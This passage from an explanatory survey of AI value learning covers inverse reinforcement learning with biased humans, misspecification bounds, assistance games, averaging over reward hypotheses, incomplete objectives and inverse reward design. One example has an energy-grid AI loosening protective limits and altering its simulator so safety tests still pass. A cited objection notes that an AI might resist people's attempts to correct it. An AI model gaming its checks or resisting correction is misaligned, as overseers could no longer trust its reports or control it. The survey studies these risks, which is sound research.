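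The third problem is that the AI may see only part of a long-term plan. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but a small error elsewhere in it might bring it below 99%, and the AI would then choose the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect the right model to predict the details better, since the way people study or work usually shows what they are aiming at. But they point out that linguists' theories once led people to expect that language models with tree-shaped grammars would predict text best, and simpler models that treated language as a sequence of words did better.

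They also ran a small simulation of procrastination. A person has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes one unit of effort, relaxing takes none, and the AI has to infer how much the finished paper is worth to the person. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never, but this person waits until the last possible day. An AI that assumed the person was rational apart from random noise was very confident after six days that the paper was worth less than the effort. When the person finally wrote it, the AI's estimate went back to about where it had started, because the AI now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second AI, whose model allowed for people who give too much weight to the present, never became confident that the person didn't care about the paper.

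### Modelling people's mistakes

The second AI did better because its designers had anticipated the mistake the person was making. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) develops this approach for two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and inconsistent preferences over time. It models the second with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. When the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 once the 30 days have passed.

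A *naive* person does not foresee such changes of mind, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around them. In the paper's main example, someone wants to eat at a vegetarian café, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The naive person takes that route and ends up in the doughnut shop. The sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

Evans and colleagues computed a posterior over a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise from the route the person took. They gave their model three episodes in which the same person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model that did not allow for inconsistent preferences inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, and could account for the café visit only as noise.

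When 50 people saw the same three episodes, 54% said the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is compatible with an even split. Two other experiments give better evidence that people reason in this way. After seeing the person choose the café, 120 participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the short route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the long one. Participants without that background more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as the person not knowing about a closer doughnut shop, and the model's ranking was similar.

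These experiments show that the model's inferences match those of human judges fairly well, but not that they are right about what someone values. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgment is a priority. The model also covers only the mistakes its designers put into it, and assuming the wrong one can be harmful. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI that explained everything by hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that they can write it again.

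Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out for an AI that assumes nothing about planners, so Shah's team assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the AI already knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. After training it, they searched for the reward function that made its output match the observed behaviour. The data were 8,000 demonstrations on random 14-by-14 grids, from twelve kinds of simulated people. One was optimal, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of these. The score was the share of the available reward that an AI would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred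 reward function.

The average score was 67.0% when the network had learned to imitate an optimal person and 79.7% when it had learned to imitate a Boltzmann-rational one. Learning the planner from the person's own behaviour raised the score to 89.5% if the AI was given the rewards in 7,000 of the tasks, and to 86.4% if it was given none and assumed the person was near-optimal.

However, the network was only an approximate planner. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, compared with 86 to 89% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that approximate planning lost much more than learning people's biases gained. Their full results are more mixed. The exact algorithm, which assumed an optimal person, scored at least 96% for four of the five demonstrators that were biased but not noisy. But it scored only 8.7% for a demonstrator whose only flaw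 was noise, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators. How well a wrong model does seems to depend on what it is wrong about.

Their results also show that accurate prediction can be weak evidence that a method has inferred the right values. A version of the method that did not assume people are close to optimal predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that did. But acting on the reward functions that the more accurate version inferred yielded only 2.6% of the available reward.

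*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm from people's mistakes with the harm from modelling those mistakes wrongly. When the AI knew which type of mistake a person made, the type had relatively little effect on how well it inferred their rewards. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference much more. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away, and the AI concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

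### People who are still learning

Most of this work assumes that a person's way of choosing stays the same. But someone may watch films of many genres before discovering that they like thrillers most, and an AI that took the early choices as settled preferences would misjudge the person's tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees what such a person does but not how rewarding the person finds it.

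What the observer can learn depends on how the person learns. Suppose it knows only that the person has *no regret*, meaning their average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. It can then find a good policy by copying the person's most recent choice in each situation, but it can't in general learn how they value the alternatives. For example, someone who always picks the first option has no regret whether that option is the only good one or all the options are equally good.

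The observer can learn more if the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. It can then count how often the person chooses each option and calculate the differences in reward. If Alice ends up taking cake on 88% of evenings and toast on 12%, and β = 2, then cake is worth ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) ÷ 2, or about 1, more than toast. Her early choices distort the count, but they make up a shrinking share of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the observer's error, which shrinks towards zero on average if Alice learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option some of the time. They acknowledge that this model is still idealised, because real people may never reach perfect estimates.

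### How much error the inference can tolerate

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters how much an error in the model affects the reconstruction. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in each standard model still allow the inference to succeed, assuming the AI has seen the person's whole policy. Their stricter standard of success requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, and their weaker standard requires only that the two have the same best policies.

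- If the AI assumes that the person is perfectly optimal, it has no guarantee of meeting either standard when the assumption is wrong in any way.
- If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it still gets the full ranking right when its only error is in β, since that only rescales the rewards.
- The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if their mistakes don't follow the exponential formula.
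- The maximum causal entropy model gets the full ranking right when its only error is in how much weight the person gives to randomness.

The third result is encouraging because it applies to many kinds of imperfect people. But it doesn't apply to Alice if hypothesis C is true, since she then usually takes the food that is worse for her.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to a wrong assumption about where actions lead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that however small the error in the discount factor, the AI is not guaranteed to infer a reward function within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. On their scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and about 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. In their earlier paper,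 they had expected a very small error in either assumption to do little harm, but left the question open.

The reason is potential shaping, which can move reward from one time to another without changing behaviour. Suppose the AI assumes that Alice's discount factor is 0.9, and gives the state "there is cake in the house" a potential of 20. This adds 18 to the reward for walking to the bakery and subtracts 20 from the reward for whatever she eats the next day. At a discount factor of 0.9 the changes cancel, since 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0, so the AI can't tell the shaped reward function from the original. But if Alice's true discount factor is 0.95, the changes add up to 18 − 0.95 × 20 = −1. The walk is then worth −0.3 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.65 under the original rewards and −0.35 under the shaped ones, so walking is better under the original rewards and staying in is better under the shaped ones. Even if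 the true factor were 0.901, a large enough potential would reverse the choice.

A similar thing happens when the AI is wrong about where actions lead. Suppose it thinks the bakery has cake on half of all days. Values of 1.6 for finding cake and −0.4 for finding none then make the walk worth 0.6 on average, and so do values of 100.6 and −99.4. If the bakery has cake on only 40% of days, the first pair makes the walk worth 0.4 and the second makes it worth −19.4.

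Skalse and Abate also prove that the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models give no useful guarantee against small errors in the observed policy. With β = 2, Alice takes cake on 50.05% of evenings if she values it 0.001 more than toast, and on 49.95% if she values it 0.001 less. A tiny error in the recorded frequencies could therefore reverse the inferred preference. Ruling out reward functions that are close to zero overall doesn't solve the problem.

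These results all concern the worst case. An AI with a sensible prior would think it unlikely that Alice gains 18 from walking in the rain and loses 20 at the next meal. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problem, as long as the true one stays in the set. Still, designers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so the chosen factor is likely to be wrong often.

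Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They consider an AI that picks the reward function under which the data are most probable, and they measure the error in its model of the person by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their first theorem, however, shows that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, then for any dataset there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. To construct this person, they change the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset, and they think real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

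Their second theorem puts a limit on the error under an assumption called strong log-concavity:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL divergence between person and model

Here c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the assumption holds. Roughly, the assumption requires that raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails. When it holds, a more accurate model of the person lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. In their experiments with grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, either with simulated biases or with a bias derived from real players.

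The two groups' results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which rules out the shaped alternatives that Skalse and Abate's result on discount factors depends on. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, since 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but lead to opposite choices. But if cake and toast are almost equally good for Alice, buying the wrong one does her little harm. Better models of people probably improve the inferred rewards in many ordinary cases, but nobody has shown that a small error in the model is always safe.

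### When the person knows that the AI is watching

Standard IRL assumes that people act as they would alone. This assumption fails when someone works with a robot that is trying to help, because they may choose an action partly to show the robot what they want. In an *assistance game*, which models this situation, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. At each step the person acts, then the robot updates its beliefs about the reward function and acts.

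*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much can go wrong if the robot ignores that the person may be signalling. In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will add a third block and the robot a fourth. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

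Suppose that the person wants the wide shape, and that the robot starts by giving it a probability of b. The person places a block at the side. A literal robot, which reads actions only as steps in the task, reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. Bayes' rule gives

P(wide | block at the side) = b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

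This is the highest probability the robot can give the wide shape after one action, even if it assumes that people never make mistakes. If b is below 1/3, that probability is below 1/2. With b = 0.2, for example, it is 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape and finished it with a block at the side, so nothing the person can do produces the wide shape.

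The person is stuck partly because they have only one action left. In a longer task, a second action that was ambiguous in the same way would raise the probability from 1/3 to 1/2, but a robot can do a lot of damage before it sees that action.

The remedy is for the robot to treat the action as a deliberate signal. It imagines a person who expects to work with a slightly random literal robot and chooses the action that will work out best. With b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the literal robot, that robot would follow a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The expected scores are then:

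| What the person wants | Places a block at the side | Places a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the wide shape should place the block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape should place it on top. If the robot assumes that people reliably make the better choice, it will conclude with certainty that a person who places the block at the side wants the wide shape, whatever the value of b was.

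Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in a class of tasks they call *action-separable*, where each goal has signalling actions that no other goal shares, and signalling doesn't reduce the reward the person can earn. Here, both shapes can still earn the full 2 points. One round of this reasoning then gives the best strategy for both the person and the robot, and the robot can compute it quickly. This is useful because assistance games are generally too hard to solve exactly. In tasks where one action is the best signal for several goals, the person can convey only part of what they want.

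Critics point out that this approach depends on people signalling, and the block example shows this is a serious concern. Suppose 20% of users want the wide shape and nobody signals, so those who want the tall shape place their block at the side half the time. The literal robot builds the wrong shape for 20% of users. The signal-reading robot builds the wrong one for half of the other 80%, or 40% of users. If nobody signals, the signal-reading robot makes more mistakes than the literal robot whenever fewer than a third of users want the wide shape (b < 1/3), which is exactly when the literal robot can't be redirected.

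Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that reading actions as signals makes the robot more responsive to the person, even if its model of the person is inaccurate. Their point concerns control more than accuracy. A user who notices that a block at the side leads to the wide shape can get either shape from then on, which no amount of practice would make possible with the literal robot. Whether this makes up for the extra mistakes depends on how quickly users learn how the robot interprets their actions. The paper's experiments calculate the robot's beliefs in the block task, so they don't test this.

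## Acting on the single most probable reconstruction

Even an AI with an accurate model of how Alice chooses will usually have several reconstructions left in its posterior. The simplest thing it can do is keep the most probable one and optimise that. The case against doing so has four premises:

1. Several reconstructions fit the evidence.
2. They agree about familiar situations and disagree about some new ones.
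3. Strongly optimising one of them tends to lead to situations where they disagree.
4. Some of those situations are very bad according to the others.

If all four are true, an AI that strongly optimises one reconstruction may do great harm whenever a different one is correct.

The first premise is hard to deny for any realistic amount of evidence. Alice's evenings, for example, fit hypotheses A and C equally well.

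The second premise is true in many cases, because evidence from one set of situations may give no information about others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who tests a robot on maps that contain only grass, dirt and a target. Every possible reward for crossing lava leads to the same behaviour on those maps, but once the robot meets lava, its behaviour can depend heavily on that reward.

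Different reconstructions don't always call for different actions, though. If they differ only in scale, the same actions are best under all of them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a more general result. If some policy has no expected regret over the posterior in every environment under consideration, then the best policy for the average reward is also optimal under every reconstruction that still has some probability. An AI in this position can act on the average without knowing which reconstruction is correct.

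### Clearing out the attic

Suppose Alice asks her AI to clear out her attic, which contains the box of her late father's letters. The AI can throw everything away (X) or throw away everything except the box (Y). It has three reconstructions left:

| Reconstruction | Probability | X: clear everything | Y: keep the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice wants the space and doesn't care about the letters | 0.4 | 10 | 8 |
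| 2. The letters remind her of her father | 0.3 | −100 | 7 |
| 3. She wants to pass the letters on to her children | 0.3 | −100 | 7 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | −56 | 7.4 |

An AI that uses only reconstruction 1 throws the letters away, because under that reconstruction throwing them away is worth 10 and keeping them is worth 8. The expected value of throwing them away is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−100) = −56. An AI that averages over all the reconstructions keeps the letters, for an expected value of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4.

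Reconstruction 1 is the most probable of the three, but it is more likely to be wrong than right. It ranks first only because the table lists two reasons for caring about the letters separately. If the designer had merged them into "Alice cares about the letters", the merged reconstruction would have had a probability of 0.6, and an AI that kept only the most probable one would have saved the box. The averages would have stayed the same. In a related point about continuous rewards, Ramachandran and Amir argue that the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks, and that the mean represents it better than the highest peak does.

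The AI could also ask Alice about the letters. If her answer settled the matter, the AI would choose X under reconstruction 1 and Y under the other two, for an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2. This is 0.8 better than keeping the box without asking, so the question is worth up to 0.8. This difference is the *value of information*, the improvement in the expected result from learning something before acting. If interrupting Alice would harm her by more than 0.8, the AI should keep the box without asking.

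Asking Alice may not help if her answer is unreliable. The AI should throw the letters away only if it is more than 98.2% sure that she doesn't care about them, since the possible gain is 2 and the possible loss is 107. Suppose her answer is correct 90% of the time, perhaps because she has forgotten what is in the box. If she says she doesn't care, the probability of reconstruction 1 rises from 40% to 86%, which is still too low to justify throwing the letters away. The AI should also keep them if she says she does care, so it has no reason to ask.

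An AI that has dropped reconstructions 2 and 3 also sees no point in asking, but for a worse reason. It expects to get 10 from X with or without an answer. But a reliable answer would raise the expected value of its actions for Alice from −56 to 8.2.

### The average is a single target too

Averaging saves the letters, but it still leaves the AI with one fixed reward function. The proof is short. Let w(s) be how often a policy is expected to visit state s, with later visits discounted. This depends on the policy and the environment but not on Alice's values. If reconstruction i has probability pᵢ and gives state s a reward of Rᵢ(s), the policy's expected reward over the posterior is

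Σᵢ pᵢ × (Σₛ w(s) × Rᵢ(s)) = Σₛ w(s) × (Σᵢ pᵢ × Rᵢ(s))

The right-hand side is the policy's value under the average reward function. So if an AI maximises expected reward and can't learn anything more about Alice's values, it acts the same whether it keeps the whole posterior or replaces it with the average. In the attic, an AI with three reconstructions acts exactly like one whose designer told it that X is worth −56 and Y is worth 7.4. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the same reasoning to any rule for where actions lead, so the result also holds in new environments, as long as every reconstruction assigns rewards to what happens there.

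Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the expected reward therefore ignores the uncertainty they computed, and they plan for the worst case instead. The full posterior is also useful when the AI can learn. An AI that stores only −56 and 7.4 can't use Alice's answer, because it has discarded the possibilities those numbers came from.

Choi and Kim argue that the most probable reward function can be better to act on than the average over the posterior. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The true reward is 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 in between, and the expert always tries to move right. The AI sees the expert's choice in every state and has to infer the rewards at the two ends. Even when the prior is centred on the true rewards,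 the best policy for the average posterior reward wrongly chooses to stay at the left end, while the best policy for the most probable reward copies the expert.

The average goes wrong because it includes reward functions under which the expert was making mistakes. Choi and Kim's observation model allows for such mistakes, although this expert made none. If the AI knew that the expert was perfect, it could rule those functions out. The remaining functions all satisfy the same linear inequalities, so their average would too, and the expert's policy would be optimal for it.

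Choi and Kim also compared the two approaches on larger grids. With the same likelihood and the correct prior, the most probable reward led to smaller losses than the average reward on all four types of problem where both methods gave results (0.16 to 0.77, compared with 0.50 to 2.21). Some of this difference may arise because the average was approximated by sampling. More importantly, these experiments tested the AI in the environment where it had watched the expert, while the case against keeping one reconstruction is about new situations, where copying the expert is no longer enough.

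### When committing to one reconstruction is best

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved the theorem about irrational agents, describes a case where an AI loses nothing by acting on the most probable reconstruction. A robot can move between three squares in a row. It assigns 50.1% probability to a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for each turn on the left square, and 49.9% to one that gives a reward of 1 for each turn on the right square. It can't learn which is correct.

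The best policy is to go left and stay there, for an expected reward of 0.501 a turn. Moving back and forth would earn only 0.25 a turn, though it may seem fairer, because the robot would spend half its time on the middle square. Even someone who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to a robot that stayed on one side before knowing which reward function would turn out more probable, because they would have had an equal chance of being favoured and would have expected less from a robot that split its time.

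The most probable reward function and the average lead to the same choice here because each turn can achieve only one of the two possible goals, and both are equally easy to achieve. The choices differ if Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 under the "left" reward function and 0.5 under the "right" one. Its expected reward is 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.60, so a robot that averages goes there. A robot that keeps only the most probable reward function still goes left, where it expects to earn 1. Compromises like this make averaging much less risky because they earn some reward under every reconstruction.

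The opposite can also happen. If a square is worth 1.5 under "left" and −0.1 under "right", its expected reward is 0.70, so a robot that averages will choose it over the ordinary left square even though its reward is negative under "right".

Rohin Shah, who led the work on learning people's biases, replied that the example rules out learning. If the robot could spend one of its first 100 turns on a question that revealed the true reward, it would earn 99 instead of the expected 50.1 from going left immediately. Shah thinks that when an AI can gather information about the true reward, optimising either the most probable reward or the average is almost always worse than gathering it. Armstrong agreed that an AI will go wrong if it can learn but acts as though it can't.

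Armstrong lists four conditions under which people shouldn't worry too much about Goodhart's law when an AI can't learn more. The AI should use a probability-weighted mixture of reward functions. The mixture should include the right reward function and not give it an unfairly low probability. The reward functions should be on comparable scales. They should also reflect diminishing returns if the things people value have them.

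The attic example shows how easily averaging can fail without these conditions. Suppose the AI multiplies both rewards in reconstruction 1 by 100. Alice's preferences under that reconstruction are the same as before, but the average is now 340 for X and 324.2 for Y, so the AI throws the letters away. The AI may not be able to tell from her behaviour alone which scale is right. Armstrong proposes normalising the reward functions before mixing them, although he says every standard way of doing this introduces some distortion.

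A preference for simple explanations can do similar damage. Suppose reconstructions 2 and 3 each take 10 more bits to describe than reconstruction 1, and the AI halves their weight for each extra bit. Their combined probability falls from 60% to about 0.15%, well below the 1.8% at which keeping the box becomes the better choice. Armstrong thinks this condition is the hardest to meet, because proxies tend to be simpler than what people want.

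Diminishing returns stop a small difference in probability from deciding everything. If the reward for another turn on a square falls slowly with the number of turns already spent there, Armstrong's robot should keep returning to both squares, whatever probabilities it gives them. This seems closer to most human values, since twice as much friendship would not make up for a world without any fun.

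Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, suggests a way to account for values that nobody has listed. In his example, a robot loses 1 point for each turn it takes to reach a flag. If its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but crushes some vases. If they also listed the vases, the robot would crush the next thing they forgot. Instead, the designers can treat the baby as one example of what people value and estimate how often people care about objects of unknown types. If people value one in six, at 10 points each, crushing two such objects has an expected loss of 3.3 points, which the robot can compare with the points it would lose by taking a longer route.

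The estimate of how many objects people value may itself be too low. In Armstrong's example, people start by saying they value one in twelve objects. After several accidents they raise the figure to one in six, but in hindsight they value one in three. The robot can notice that people keep underestimating and use the higher figure before they do.

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objected that an AI that never resolved its uncertainty could waste a vast amount of resources on values people might have had but don't. It might also resist people's attempts to work out what they want, since their conclusions could differ from its mixture. Armstrong accepts the waste to avoid something worse, especially if human values have diminishing returns. But Dai's second point is a serious problem for any AI that has a mixture as its permanent goal. Keeping such an AI safe would depend largely on having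 a reliable way to correct it or switch it off.

### What happens to things the reward function leaves out

An AI can unintentionally reach situations where reconstructions disagree. Suppose one option in a thousand is worth 10 under reconstruction 1 and −100 under the others, and the rest are worth at most 8 under reconstruction 1. An AI that optimises reconstruction 1 and compares ten options has about a 1% chance of finding an option worth 10. If it compares 10,000, it will almost certainly find one and choose it.

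Limited resources can also lead to the same result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about, where more of each is better. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor. Raising any attribute uses resources, lowering it frees them, and the total is limited. The AI's reward function includes only some of the attributes. The AI gradually changes the world until this reward is as high as possible, or keeps raising it if there is no maximum.

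Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward function ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase something in the reward function, and get more reward.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the AI's reward function includes only revenue and engagement, the total may rise at first, to as much as 20 when all four are at 5. But the AI keeps going until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each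 and the other two are at 0, for a total of 14.1.

The harm stops there because, with squares, a negative value would use up resources again. In the theorem, lowering an attribute always frees resources, so much worse outcomes are possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition for this. For every level of true utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must be *compact*, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for any incomplete reward function and any level of true utility, a low enough floor for an omitted attribute guarantees that the AI will eventually push utility down to that level or below. A sufficient condition is that, under some further assumptions, each attribute matters less and less relative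 to the resources it uses as it increases.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was positive overall, but it mentioned concerns that the results may not apply to current real-world settings and that the conditions are hard to interpret. The philosopher Sven Neth develops the second concern in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) and argues that compactness is the wrong condition.

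Neth uses an example with two equally valuable features, happiness x and beauty y. Both have a floor of 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An AI that maximises only happiness ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, a total of 4.25. That is worse than a world that started at 3 for each, with a total of 6, but slightly better than one that started at 2 for each, with a total of 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee that optimisation does any harm. If the floor for beauty were −10 instead, the AI would end with a total of about −5.7, worse than either starting point.

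Neth also argues that compactness rules out too much. It fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet optimising the wrong thing can obviously be harmful in a world with such a limit. Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every achievable state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every achievable state in which it is at its floor is worse than the present.

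Under Minimal Balance, an AI that fully optimises an incomplete reward function can't reach the best achievable state. Under Actual Balance, it ends up in a worse state than it started in. Neth's example always satisfies Minimal Balance, since the best state has both features at about 3.3. The example satisfies Actual Balance if both features start at 3, but not if they start at 2.

These conditions are easier to check against real cases, but Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove. Once the first theorem has shown that omitted features go to their floors, the condition only adds that this is worse than the present. How often that is true depends on the features. For Alice, losing every letter from her father may outweigh any improvement to her attic, but she would probably accept losing all the dust. The results also describe only where optimisation ends, and Neth notes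 that they don't show how long it takes to get there.

The AI could avoid the harm by leaving omitted attributes unchanged. Every gain in its reward would then be a real gain, but the AI would have to protect many things that nobody had listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can replace the reward function at regular intervals. If the AI might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the AI wastes nothing, the person can choose the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, let the AI improve those for a while, and then choose again. Combining frequent updates with protection for omitted attributes eventually leads to the best achievable state.

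Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every attribute and how much it matters, when people use incomplete reward functions because those things are hard to measure. Neth more modestly suggests stopping the AI when things start getting worse, and then looking for a better reward function. People would then only need to know whether things are improving, though even this can be hard to tell if the damage is delayed or has other possible causes. The AI must also let people switch it off.

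Averaging over reconstructions helps with some omissions. If Alice's AI assigns any probability to her caring about the letters, the average reward usually includes them, though perhaps with too little weight. But the average can't include something that is missing from every reconstruction.

### How much harm strong optimisation can do

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flawed rewards have been harmless. They ask when a more capable system would do serious damage.

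Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A very capable robot that maximises a random reward function may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call an AI's performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance of these two robots. In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes, which an incompetent AI couldn't make, may cause a catastrophic blackout.

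Their main theorem concerns how much information about the designer's values a reward function must contain to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(v ‖ u)

Here v is the threshold, and u is the average result of maximising the best reward function chosen without information about the designer's values, plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. When p is small, any single good outcome the designer describes will probably be impossible, so the reward function has to identify many alternatives.

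Whether this requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily provide. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger figure for a real coding agent. They suggest specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The bound would be that large only if acceptable outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

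The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, since someone who learns that Alice treasures one of her father's letters can guess that she treasures the rest. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes, where an AI that knows the value of one member knows the value of all of them. They argue that the requirement may stay just as large if similar outcomes are about equally easy to reach. But they still assume that the groups are independent, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem therefore explains how competence could turn a flawed reward into a catastrophe, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how likely this is.

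Marklund and colleagues also show that weaker optimisation can be useful. Suppose the AI has to stay close to a harmless starting policy, and some of the equally promising starting policies are in fact better than others. Then, however little information the designer can provide, some combination of reward function and level of optimisation gives a better expected result than the starting policy. They call this Goldilocks' law. Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour or by stopping its training early. The theorem proves that a suitable level exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

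Limiting optimisation also limits how much good the AI can do. The theorem about catastrophe applies only when the designer fixes the reward function before the AI learns about its environment, so Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the AI keep learning what people want while it works. It could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and people could correct it when they saw what it was doing. The researchers have not yet shown when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

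## Inverse reward design: a written goal as evidence of what was meant

People who write a reward function usually try it in a few situations and stop editing once the AI behaves well in them. The finished function is good evidence of what they want in those situations but may be arbitrary everywhere else. In *inverse reward design* (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the AI therefore treats the written function, the *proxy reward*, as an observation about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

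"Inverse Reward Design" compares interpreting a reward function to how people understand language. If someone says that some of the apples are red, a listener usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, a designer who tested a robot on a map with grass, and wanted it to stay off the grass, would probably have written a reward function that kept it off. But if the map had no lava, the designer had no reason to think about lava, so a reward function that ignores it is not evidence that lava is harmless.

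### The designer's problem and its inverse

Singh and colleagues had earlier defined the *reward design problem*, which has four parts:

- the true reward function
- an environment without rewards
- the set of proxy rewards the designer could write
- a model of how the AI will behave when it optimises a given proxy

The designer looks for a proxy reward function that makes the AI collect a lot of true reward. Singh's group studied when an AI with limited abilities does better with a reward function that differs from the true one. In inverse reward design, the designer is the one with limited abilities, and the proxy differs from the true reward because designers make mistakes.

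In the inverse problem, the AI knows everything except the true reward, and it also sees which proxy the designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this observation model:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment)

This is the Boltzmann formula applied to choosing a reward function instead of choosing between cake and toast. A high β means the designer is good at writing reward functions that work in the training environment.

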